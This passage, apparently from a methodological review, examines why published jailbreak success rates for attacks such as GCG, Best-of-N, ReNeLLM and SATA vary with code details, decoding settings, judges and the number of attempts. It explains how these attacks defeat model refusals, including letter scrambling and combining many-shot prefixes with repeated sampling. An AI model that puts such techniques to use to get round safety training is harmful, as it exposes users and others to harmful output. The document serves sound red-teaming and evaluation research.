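The figures in the table can't show that the choice of symbol matters. Success rates differ by five to ten points between symbols, but every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a test on 20 requests, so these gaps would be one or two requests. The table also gives only one result per string, and running the exclamation marks twice might well have produced differences of the same size. The figures are better evidence of a difference between the two attacks, because TAO-Attack is ahead by 30 to 35 points, or six to seven requests out of 20, whichever string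 it starts from.

The result of a single run can be reused for years. In the main comparison by Xu and colleagues, the success rates for all nine earlier attacks are identical to those that Jia and colleagues published in 2024, on all three models that both papers tested. Rerunning several random searches would almost certainly have changed at least a few of these numbers, so most of them were presumably copied. If chance made GCG's 54% on Llama 2 7B Chat slightly too high or too low in 2024, the 2026 table repeats that error.

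### Why the lowest loss doesn't identify the best run

Running the attack several times and keeping the suffix with the lowest loss only partly solves the problem of variable runs. The loss measures how likely the model is to begin its response with a particular opening, which is only loosely related to whether it gives a harmful answer.

One reason is that the formula scores each token of the opening as if the model had already written all the earlier ones. For example, two suffixes might target the same 15-token opening, which starts with "Sure". With the first suffix, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 30% and "I" (the start of "I cannot") the other 70%, but once "Sure" is written, every later token is nearly certain. The loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.2. With the second suffix, the model gives each of the 15 tokens a probability of 90%, for a loss of −15 · ln 0.9, about 1.6. Under greedy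 decoding, the model will write the whole opening with the second suffix, but with the first it will begin with "I" and probably refuse, despite the lower loss.

The model may also write the target opening and then refuse, as Jia and colleagues show in one example. When they changed the target text so that the model also had to state that its output was harmful, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 54% to 82%, although the average search took 955 steps instead of 510. Xu and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote even this opening and followed it with something harmless. When they added the same wording to TAO-Attack, its success rate fell from 100% to 65%. Nobody has yet found a target text that reliably indicates a successful jailbreak.

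Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that keeping only the lowest-loss suffix from a GCG run misses suffixes from intermediate steps that do get a harmful answer. Two runs may therefore differ partly because one discarded a suffix that would have worked. A team can avoid this by trying many suffixes on the target and keeping those that work, but it should then report a many-trial rate because it has made many attempts per request.

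### A stable result near 100%

The best counter-evidence comes from *SALSA* (Rajput and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small neural network on 1,686 suffixes from earlier GCG runs, including intermediate ones. The network generates new suffixes in a fraction of a second, with no search. SALSA tries 100 of them on each request, under many-trial scoring. On 100 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate averaged 98.6% across five seeds, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points.

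This spread is much smaller than the 30 points that Meade and colleagues found on Llama 2 7B Chat, but rates so close to 100% have little room to vary. If a rate averages *m* over many runs, its standard deviation can't exceed √(*m*(1 − *m*)), which is 50 points when *m* is 50% and about 12 when it is 98.6%. If the requests also succeed or fail independently of each other, the binomial formula for 100 requests gives five points at 50% and 1.2 points at 98.6%, almost exactly what Rajput and colleagues measured. Their result is what chance would produce at this success rate, so it is weak evidence of how stable the attack would be on a tougher model.

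Rajput and colleagues had such a model in GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024. SALSA's success rate on it was 45%, which leaves plenty of room for variation in both directions. They ran only one seed there because each further seed would have meant paying for 10,000 more answers. Their 95% interval of 36% to 55% reflects the number of requests, not how much the result would change with another seed.

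The hundred attempts also reduce the effect of luck with individual suffixes. With one suffix per request, SALSA's success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat was 5%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, 25 attempts would succeed on 72% of requests and 100 attempts on 99%. The reported rates were 73% and 96%. Even if a new seed completely changed which suffix works on which request, the overall rate would hardly change.

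These figures also help to reconcile the two findings on transfer. SALSA's training suffixes came from GCG runs on three small models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.1 families, none of which was a target. Suffixes that break Llama 2 13B Chat can evidently be learned from other models, but a single suffix rarely works. Meade and colleagues tested one universal suffix at a time and were careful not to claim that transferable suffixes don't exist.

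Finally, the five seeds repeated only the last stage of the attack. Rajput and colleagues drew new suffixes from the same trained network, which had already pooled the results of many lucky and unlucky GCG runs. A full rerun would repeat the GCG searches, collect new suffixes and train a new network, and any of these steps could change the rate. Even the results of sampling from one network may vary more than the five seeds suggest. The paper's main table reports 96% for the same attack on the same model, more than two standard deviations below the five-seed average. That run can't have been one of the five, because any five whole-number percentages that include 96 and average 98.6 have a standard deviation above the reported 1.1.

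## The same attack in different code

Published attack success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat run from 3% in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a test set with a public leaderboard, to 91% in a paper by Beyer and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues reported 31.8%, and Jia and colleagues reported 54%. All four ran a separate search for each request, so an unlucky choice of one suffix for all requests can't explain the spread.

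The four teams also used different requests, judges and scoring rules. Chao and colleagues attribute their low figure mostly to harder requests and a stricter judge. They also gave Llama 2 a long system prompt telling it to be safe, while Beyer and colleagues gave it none. With so many differences, comparing the papers can't show how much any one detail matters. Measuring that requires changing one detail while holding the rest fixed.

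### One missing token

Beyer and colleagues ran two versions of GCG against Llama 2 7B Chat, with the same settings and the same 100 HarmBench requests. After 250 steps, the version that accounted for an invisible token had broken 91% of the requests, and the version that didn't had broken 63%. The target model answered the current prompt at every step, so both rates allow many attempts per request.

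Llama 2 starts every answer with a whitespace token before the first word, so the affirmative opening that GCG aims for has to start with that token too. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, doesn't add it, even with the correct chat template, so a programmer has to insert it by hand. Otherwise, GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model begin with "Sure" without the whitespace token before it.

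Suppose the model gives the white space a 99.9% probability of being the first token. "Sure" can have at most 0.1%, which adds at least −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss, however willing the model is to comply. The search has to move probability away from the white space, which Beyer and colleagues note is much harder than moving it between ordinary words. In their experiment, the loss of the correct version quickly fell to less than half that of the faulty one.

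A team could easily miss this mistake and publish the 63% in good faith. The program runs without an error message, and the answer looks normal on screen because the software usually drops the white space when it turns tokens back into text.

The gap of 28 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about five standard errors on 100 requests, even for two independent samples. The coding error also affects some target models more than others. The faulty code would work as well as the correct code on a model that doesn't start its answers with a white space. A team that used the faulty code to compare such a model with Llama 2 would make Llama 2 look safer than it is, and could easily rank the two models incorrectly.

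*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolkit for jailbreak research, also reports an improvement of up to 28% from fixing how GCG handles tokens on Llama 2 7B. The paper comes from the same research group and its result may well overlap with this experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Template, filter and precision

In a second experiment, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model, in six setups. They describe all six as genuine attempts a researcher might make. The results are again many-trial rates after 250 steps, each based on 100 requests.

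| Chat template | Token filter | Number format | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Strict | BF16 | 77% |
| Hugging Face | Strict | BF16 | 85% |
| Meta | nanoGCG | BF16 | 78% |
| Meta | Non-ASCII allowed | BF16 | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | Int8 | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | BF16 | 47% |

**Chat template.** Meta, the model's developer, recommends one template, but the widely used Hugging Face software uses another by default. The template is part of the model's input, so any difference in it changes the probabilities that GCG uses. *AdversariaLLM* reports that some templates insert the current date, so the same code can give different results on different days.

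**Token filter.** GCG edits a list of tokens, but a chatbot user can only type text, and some token lists can't come from any text. For example, if a request ends in "web" and the suffix starts with "site", a tokenizer may read the typed result as the single token "website". A user then couldn't carry out an attack that relies on two separate tokens. nanoGCG, a standard implementation of the attack, turns the suffix into text and back into tokens to check whether the tokens change. This check misses merges at the edges of the suffix, so the strict filter checks the whole conversation. It also blocks some control tokens that nanoGCG lets through.

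**Number format.** BF16 stores each model parameter in 16 bits, and Int8 uses 8. Rounding the parameters changes the model slightly, so an attack on the Int8 version is, strictly speaking, an attack on a different model.

The five setups with a system prompt range from 71% to 85%. Beyer and colleagues attribute this 14-point spread to implementation details, but some of it is probably chance. With 100 requests, each rate has a standard deviation of about four points. If all five setups had the same true rate and each used its own sample of requests, the highest and lowest would typically be about ten points apart. The setups all used the same 100 requests, which removes some of this noise, but GCG still makes separate random draws in each one.

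Beyer and colleagues also write that the Int8 model had a 14% lower success rate, but this compares it with the Hugging Face row, which also differs in its template. The drop is six points when compared with the row that differs only in number format, or about one standard error for independent samples. Numerical precision may matter here, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does.

Leaving out the system prompt had a much clearer effect. It reduced the rate from 77% to 47%, a drop of more than four standard errors. Meta recommended using no system prompt for Llama 2, and Beyer and colleagues followed that advice in their white-space experiment. A researcher who left it out for Llama 3.1, from habit or by mistake, would get a misleadingly low rate and report a far safer model.

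The token filter shows that a common bug need not have a large effect. *AdversariaLLM* checked 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. Its stricter filter rejected 56.4% of them and nanoGCG's filter rejected 54.7%, and the difference affected 94% of the runs. In the worst cases, 15% of the candidates that passed nanoGCG's filter were impossible to type. On Llama 3.1, however, switching filters changed the success rate by only one percentage point. The stricter filter is still useful because an attack that nobody can type isn't evidence of a danger to users.

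### How much of the answer to generate

Mazeika and colleagues found that answer length had an effect of up to 30%, about as large as that of the white-space token. With a judge that searches for refusal phrases, like theirs, and greedy decoding, longer answers can only lower the success rate or leave it unchanged. This is because a longer answer begins with the same text as a shorter one, and the extra tokens can only add refusal phrases.

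A judge that looks for harmful content can push the rate the other way, because an answer cut off early may end before the harmful part. Some models also refuse first and then comply. A phrase search counts such an answer as a failed attack, while a good content judge counts it as a success if the answer is long enough to reach the harmful part.

Other researchers haven't adopted HarmBench's 512-token limit as a standard. JailbreakBench defaults to 150 tokens, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses 300 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 500 for GPT-4.1 mini. Beyer and colleagues prefer to let the model finish and judge the full answer. This is closest to what a user would see and avoids an arbitrary limit, but it takes more computation.

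### Where and when the model runs

Software often generates answers to several prompts at once to save time. With greedy decoding, this shouldn't change the answers, apart from small rounding effects. *AdversariaLLM* reports much larger differences. On Llama 3.1 8B, the standard code for grouped prompts gave the same answer as running the prompt alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the toolkit's own code.

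The exact figures are doubtful. In an appendix to the same paper, the two answers diverge after an average of 7.5 tokens with the standard code and about 53 with the toolkit. If 71% of the toolkit's answers had matched for all 256 tokens, its average would have been at least 180. The toolkit did better on both measures for this model, but slightly worse than the standard code on Phi-3 Mini. Answers with different wording can also get the same verdict, for example if both are refusals.

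Moving a model to a hosted service seems to matter less. When Chao and colleagues ran some models, particularly Vicuna, through Together AI, the attack's success rate changed by at most one to three requests out of 100.

A hosted model can also change over time. Chao and colleagues tested GCG suffixes that worked on Vicuna against OpenAI's models, and the suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% to GPT-4. After releasing the suffixes, they tested them again on 5 June 2024 and got about 5% on the GPT models. GPT-4 had started at about that level, so almost all of the fall must have been on GPT-3.5. They think OpenAI had probably patched its models. They had used a date-stamped version of GPT-3.5, so giving the version number may not be enough to make such a result repeatable.

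The original 47% is still correct as the rate for a particular service at a particular time, but anyone who tries to reproduce it now could mistake a change in the service for an error in the code. The JailbreakBench leaderboard therefore records the date of each test and whether the model ran locally or on a hosted service.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

So far the comparisons have involved known changes to one attack's code. Using someone else's attack is usually harder, because the paper leaves out details and the original code may be missing. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers. One model turned each paper into a plan, a second wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. For 22 attacks, the agents could also read the original code.

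Fang and colleagues then matched each paper's target model, requests, settings and judge as closely as they could. Most of the targets were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, from 2023 and 2024. None of the 30 attacks uses gradients, so GCG is not among them.

On average, the rebuilt attacks came within 0.26 points of the published success rates. The individual gaps ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, and six of them were larger than ten points:

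| Attack | Published rate | Rebuilt rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

The average is so close to zero because gaps in opposite directions cancel. It is useful for checking whether published rates are generally exaggerated, and it gives no sign that they are. The size of the gaps is a better guide to whether a single rebuilt attack can be trusted. Fang and colleagues put the average size, ignoring direction, at 5.7 points.

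That figure appears to be slightly too low, because three gaps in the full table don't match the rates beside them. QueryAttack went from 82.2% to 84.0%, a gap of +1.8, but the table has +1.2. For RTS-Attack the rates give −4.2 but the table has −2.2, and for TrojFill they give −9.5 but the table has −6.3. Recalculating from the rates gives an average gap size of 5.9 points and leaves the +0.26 unchanged. The standard deviation of the gaps is about eight points.

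Differences in code may explain only part of the gaps between the published and rebuilt rates, and the results don't show how much. More than half of the rebuilt rates are even-numbered percentages, which suggests that many tests used only 50 requests. If an attack's true success rate were 85%, the difference between the rates measured in two independent samples of that size would have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. Hosted models may also have changed since the original papers, and GPT-4o replaced the human judges for three attacks.

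### Repairing only the low results

When a rebuilt attack's success rate was more than ten points below the published rate, Fang and colleagues had another agent repair it. They kept the new version if its success rate was at least as high as before. Six attacks went through this process. They report that the average gap for these six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points, though the final rates in their table give −5.7. Without the repairs, the average gap across all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 to −2 points instead of +0.26.

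Some repairs probably fixed real mistakes. But the rule would raise the average even if the repairs did nothing, because a second test of the same code will sometimes score higher by luck, and the rule discards any lower score. Nobody applied the same process to the four attacks that scored more than ten points too high.

A success rate well above the published one can also mean that the reimplementation is wrong. Fang and colleagues explain the 20-point excess for SATA-MLM partly by stronger retries in their version, which may make it a better attack but not quite the one in the original paper. A fairer procedure would review every large gap in either direction, and accept a change because it brings the code closer to the original method rather than because it brings the success rate closer to a target.

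Fang and colleagues rebuilt the ReNeLLM attack five more times, each time replacing one of the three models with Kimi K2.5 or leaving out the planning or checking stage. The success rates were between 54% and 66%, and they describe the drop from the main version's 72.4% as a loss of performance. But the published rate was 58.9%, and all five versions came closer to it than the main one did.

### What the original code adds

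Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both with and without access to the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the published papers. The separate gains were very uneven:

| Attack | Gain from access to the code, in points |
|---|---|
| GTA | 48.6 |
| SATA-MLM | 34.8 |
| SATA-ELP | 10.1 |
| EquaCode | 5.3 |
| ABJ | 5.2 |

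These gains average 20.8 points, slightly more than the 19.8-point difference between the two overall rates, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. The choice of attacks is a more serious problem, because Fang and colleagues picked some of them for having rebuilt versions that had exceeded the published rates by the most. It is therefore unsurprising that the average with the code is above 77.0%, and the selection probably exaggerates the benefit of the code.

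The full table shows a smaller effect in the same direction. The eight attacks that the agents rebuilt from the paper alone averaged 4.5 points below their published rates, while the 22 with code averaged 2.0 points above. The comparison is loose because the two groups contain different attacks.

According to Fang and colleagues, the code mostly supplied details missing from the papers, such as default settings, longer background text and strict rules for answer format. These details matter most for attacks with many interacting parts. GTA, which conducts a conversation over several turns, gained far more from them than EquaCode, which fills in a template.

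An attack's success rate also depends on how the method is interpreted, even when the code is available. GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46% when Kimi K2.5 replaced the model that wrote the plan, but was 94% with no plan at all, so a bad summary of the method was evidently worse than none. These are single rebuilds, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall of 54 points is hard to attribute to chance. Human programmers presumably misread papers too, so a low success rate from a new implementation of an old attack is weak evidence that the attack has stopped working.

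### Shared toolkits and why researchers avoid them

An obvious remedy is for everyone to use the same code. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues surveyed earlier work on automated red teaming and found at least nine different evaluation setups, with few attacks in common between papers. They built HarmBench to try to replace these setups with a single one. *AdversariaLLM* followed with 12 attacks and a companion package of 13 judges, and Jailbreak Foundry provides a common framework for its 30 attacks.

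Many researchers still write their own code. Beyer and colleagues, some of whom helped build AdversariaLLM, give several reasons. Toolkits can be unreliable or too inflexible for a new idea. They often hide the differences between models behind a complicated common interface, which is slow to learn and can hide the problems a researcher needs to see. Maintaining a toolkit takes years and brings little academic credit, so nobody can be sure it will still run when the next model comes out.

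The objection about hidden problems is the most serious. Beyer and colleagues found that both nanoGCG and HarmBench often failed to filter out impossible prompts, so popular code can spread a mistake to many papers. Their matching results might then make the mistake look like a solid finding. If the mistake affects only some models, as the white-space error does, using the same code everywhere won't make the comparison fair.

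On balance, the case for sharing code is still strong. A mistake in shared code needs fixing only once, and other people can then rerun the affected tests, whereas with 30 private versions each team has to find the mistake for itself. Jailbreak Foundry also weakens the objection about effort, since its agents needed 28 minutes on average to add an attack. But its results don't show that this would work for attacks like GCG, where small errors in handling tokens can make the attack much less effective.

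Sharing parts of a red-teaming setup is easier than sharing all of it. The AdversariaLLM team made its judges available separately because it saw judging as the part most likely to become standard. Chao and colleagues left attack code out of their standard because an attack may have to change to suit each defence. Instead, they collect the finished attack prompts, the target's answers and the verdicts. Other researchers can then test the same prompts with a new judge or a longer answer without repeating the search. They can't learn from this whether better code would have found more successful prompts.

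Researchers who use their own code can at least describe it fully. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) proposes a minimum record that includes the versions of the model, tokenizer and attack code, the numerical precision, the request format, the system prompt, the generation settings and the seeds. This record would expose most of the differences in the Llama 3.1 experiment. It would help less with the white-space error, because the two versions of GCG had the same settings and differed only in a detail of the code. To find the error, someone would have to read the code closely or compare GCG's target tokens with those Llama 2 produced. AdversariaLLM makes that comparison easier by saving every token it passes to the model at each step.

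## Decoding settings and the number of attempts

Two teams can run identical code on the same model and report very different success rates if one collects a single answer per request and the other collects hundreds. In 2023, Huang and colleagues published a jailbreak that left the harmful request unchanged and varied only the decoding settings, the rules for picking each next token. They varied the temperature, top-k (which limits the choice to the k most probable tokens) and top-p (which limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p). For each request, they sampled eight answers from each of 49 configurations, or 392 answers in total. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and a separate classifier judged it.

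According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for this attack and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that their attack was more effective. But for GCG, Huang and colleagues had sampled only one answer per request, using the suffix from its last step.

### 392 answers against one

If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 392 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁹², or about 2%. The request therefore counts as broken about 98% of the time with 392 attempts, compared with 1% of the time with one. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, for example by testing 392 of the 500 suffixes it goes through during its search.

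Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 with the same 100 requests. They sampled 49 answers from every configuration, so they could separate the effect of the settings from the effect of trying repeatedly. They added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests for which at least one of the 49 answers was a successful attack rose with temperature, top-k and top-p.

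The two results are consistent because a higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above. These changes cancelled out in the single-answer average, but they don't over 49 answers. A request whose success rate rises from 0% to 4% per try goes from never succeeding to an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, while one that falls from 50% to 46% still succeeds at least once almost every time.

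Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding settings don't raise the success rate by themselves, and that the gain comes from making many attempts with varied answers. This conclusion fits the 13B model better than the 7B model, where single-answer success also rose noticeably with temperature.

They also tested repeated sampling without a jailbreak. For each of the 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, they sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0. At least one answer succeeded on 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests are barely harmful, so the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. It does show that a jailbreak scored over 50 attempts should be compared with 50 attempts without one.

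### What greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding has the opposite problem, since it gives the same answer to a request every time, apart from small technical variations. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, depending on the first word it picks. Greedy decoding always picks the refusal, so the measured compliance rate is 0%. If a chatbot samples its answers instead, a user would get a harmful one after about ten tries on average. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk, because a request that succeeds 60% of the time may be counted as always succeeding. But on a model that usually refuses, it will mostly understate the risk.

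The first word can matter so much because each token changes the probabilities for the next one. In one example from *Leak@k* (2025), a study of models trained to forget particular facts, sampling one unlikely token of the forgotten answer made the rest of the answer far more likely.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose judging the whole distribution of answers rather than only the greedy answer. They sampled 1,024 answers to a harmful request from JailbreakBench on each of three small open models: Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. On all three, the sampled answers had a higher average harmfulness score than the greedy answer. They also tested a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten them,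 but sampling still produced some correct answers.

Their method also puts an upper limit on the chance *p* that the next answer will be harmful. If *S* of *n* sampled answers are harmful, the limit is a standard binomial one (the Clopper-Pearson bound). When *S* is zero, the 95% limit simplifies to

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After one sampled refusal, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a harmful answer per try is 95%, which is almost no information. After 1,024 refusals in a row, the limit is 0.29%. If the chance were that high, another thousand tries would produce at least one harmful answer about 95% of the time. A developer who wants to rule out success by an attacker with a thousand attempts therefore needs many more than a thousand refusals.

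For 38% of the Harry Potter questions, the upper limit on the chance that the model leaked the answer was above 10%. The true chance may be well below the limit, so the model may have leaked those answers less than 10% of the time.

Scholten and colleagues found that for two older unlearning methods, the greedy score matched the mean of the sampled scores, although individual answers varied widely. The limits they report apply only to the exact prompt tested, which an attacker can reword.

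### Best-of-N

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, combined rewording with repetition. For text, their attack scrambles some of the letters in a request, randomly changes capitalization and alters a few characters, then sends the result to the target model at temperature 1. It repeats this with new random changes until a judge flags an answer or the attempts run out. The attack doesn't use earlier failures to choose new changes, so each attempt is independent.

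The researchers made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests. Because an automated judge makes more mistakes over more attempts, they checked every flagged answer by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

With one unaltered attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests, which is one in 159, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. The rates with more attempts were much higher:

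| Target model (2024) | Best-of-N, 100 attempts | Best-of-N, 500 attempts | Best-of-N, 10,000 attempts | Unaltered request, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 56% | 78% | about 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 68% | 89% | about 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% to 15% | 24% | 50% | about 7% |

Hughes and colleagues report the last column only as ratios, and the Gemini range comes from their statement about how many successes occurred within 100 attempts. Their text gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude, but the two figures are probably swapped, because a smooth curve through each model's rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts predicts about 56% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4o. The table therefore lists 56% for Claude and 68% for GPT-4o.

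The last column shows the ablation, a test that removed the attack's random changes to the text. Without them, 500 attempts succeeded on far fewer requests. Plain repetition was much weaker against these models than against Llama 2 7B Chat, where 50 attempts reached an 83% success rate. The Llama test used milder requests, a higher temperature and no human check, so the difference can't be attributed to better safety training alone.

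Best-of-N also works at temperature zero, though less well, because the altered prompts supply most of the variety. The prompts it finds often fail when reused. Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts to the same model another 100 times at temperature 1, and they worked only 29% of the time on average across six models, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 78% success rate for Best-of-N therefore means that an attacker with 10,000 tries will usually get an answer, not that the prompt they find will work 78% of the time.

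An attack with a low single-attempt success rate can still be useful when combined with another attack. A long prefix of fake conversations in which the assistant complies succeeded 6.3% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when used alone. Adding it to Best-of-N cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274.

Hughes and colleagues found that their curves roughly followed a power law,

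−log(ASR) = *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

where *N* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are fitted for each model. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line, which makes it easy to extend. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts takes −log(ASR) from 0.89 to 0.25, which gives a *b* of about 0.28.

They fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the rate at 10,000. For text, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates. The fit doesn't explain why the curve has this shape or why some models have steeper lines than others.

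### Why the average chance isn't enough

The explanation starts from the chance *p* that a single attempt succeeds on a given request. If attempts are independent, *N* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Averaging over the requests, each with its own *p*, gives

ASR(*N*) = 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*N*]

where E means the average. With one attempt, this is just the average of *p*. With more attempts, it depends on how *p* is spread across the requests, and the single-attempt rate says nothing about that.

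Three hypothetical models have the same single-attempt success rate of 10%. On the first, every request succeeds 10% of the time. On the second, one request in ten always succeeds and the others never do. The third is in between: many requests have success rates close to zero and a few have fairly high ones (a Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1.8, explained below).

| How the chances are spread | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
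|---|---|---|---|
| Every request at 10% | 10% | 99% | 100% |
| Many near zero, a few high | 10% | 51% | 73% |
| One in ten always, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A developer who tested each request once would find the three models equally safe. But the first has almost no protection against an attacker who scripts repeated attempts, while repetition never raises the success rate against the third above 10%. For a given single-attempt rate, the worst case for the developer is always that every request has the same *p*, because any spread in *p* lowers the success rate over many attempts.

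The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng and colleagues compared Best-of-N's random text changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes. On GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, ADV-LLM did better with one attempt. Their fitted curves imply that it succeeded about 27% of the time, compared with about 15% for the random changes. The random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Papers reporting results after one attempt and after 1,000 would therefore recommend different attacks, each correctly for its own number of attempts.

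### Forecasting from a small sample

Testing thousands of attempts on every request is expensive. Feng and colleagues offer a shortcut called SABER, which assumes that *p* follows a Beta distribution across requests. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to

*p*^(α−1) · (1 − *p*)^(β−1)

The parameter α controls how many requests have a chance close to zero. When α is small, there are a lot of them. Putting this density into the formula for ASR(*N*) and integrating gives an exact result in terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions:

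1 − ASR(*N*) = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+*N*) / Γ(α+β+*N*)]

For large *N*, the second fraction is very close to *N*^(−α), so the share of unbroken requests shrinks as a power of *N*.

After *N* attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*N*. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests that hard is roughly proportional to *N*^(−α). The curve's behavior at large *N* therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest requests.

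This accounts for the line that Hughes and colleagues found, because −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR when the rate is near 100%. The formula from Feng and colleagues implies that risk grows more slowly when the line is shallower, meaning α is smaller, although they write at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small. On GPT-4.1 mini, they fitted an α of 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for random text changes. Ten times as many attempts would cut the unbroken share by 31% with ADV-LLM and 57% with random changes. If those trends continued, random changes would reach a 95% success rate after about 3,000 attempts, and ADV-LLM after more than 20 million.

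SABER makes its forecast in three steps:

1. Run *n* attempts on every request, for example 100, and count the successes on each.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most likely.
3. Take the measured rate after *n* attempts and extend it with 1 − ASR(*N*) = (1 − ASR(*n*)) · (*n*/*N*)^α.

If 75% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, about 11% should remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, which gives a forecast success rate of 89%.

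The second step avoids a mistake in the obvious method, which estimates each request's *p* as its share of successes and puts that into the formula. If a request has a 0.5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. The obvious method would then set *p* to zero, although 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. SABER treats zero successes in 100 attempts as a sign that *p* is small, without assuming that it is zero.

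To test the forecasts, Feng and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, for twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They drew 100 attempts per request from these and predicted the rate at 1,000. SABER missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. (Their introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors in their results average 1.66.)

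That average slightly overstates SABER's accuracy, because the true rate was above 97% in half of the combinations. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points, still much better than the obvious method. The largest error was six points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Underestimates are the worse kind of error in a safety test, and nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, while only two were too high.

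### What the forecast assumes

SABER assumes that, for a given request, every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. This assumption is reasonable for Best-of-N, which starts afresh each time. It doesn't hold for attacks such as PAIR, which use earlier refusals to write the next prompt, or for GCG, whose steps build on each other. It could also fail for a real chatbot if the provider blocks an account after a hundred suspicious requests or updates the model partway through.

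The test of SABER couldn't detect such problems. Feng and colleagues took both the 100 attempts and the rate to be predicted from the same randomly ordered pool of 10,000, so the small sample was bound to resemble the rest. Their prediction errors measure how well the Beta curve extrapolates under good conditions.

The Beta curve is an assumption too. It fitted acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations, but in the other three, more requests were close to 0% or 100% than it allows. It also implies that every request breaks eventually, since none has exactly zero chance of breaking on each attempt. Feng and colleagues give a variant in which a share π of requests is unbreakable, so the rate levels off at 1 − π. But 100 attempts can't distinguish a chance of zero from one in 10,000, so a small sample is little help in choosing between the two versions.

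Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In his model, the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a bell curve across requests. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so as attempts increase, the unbroken share falls increasingly faster than it would under a fixed power law. On Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, a small model from 2024, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred, with no sign of settling.

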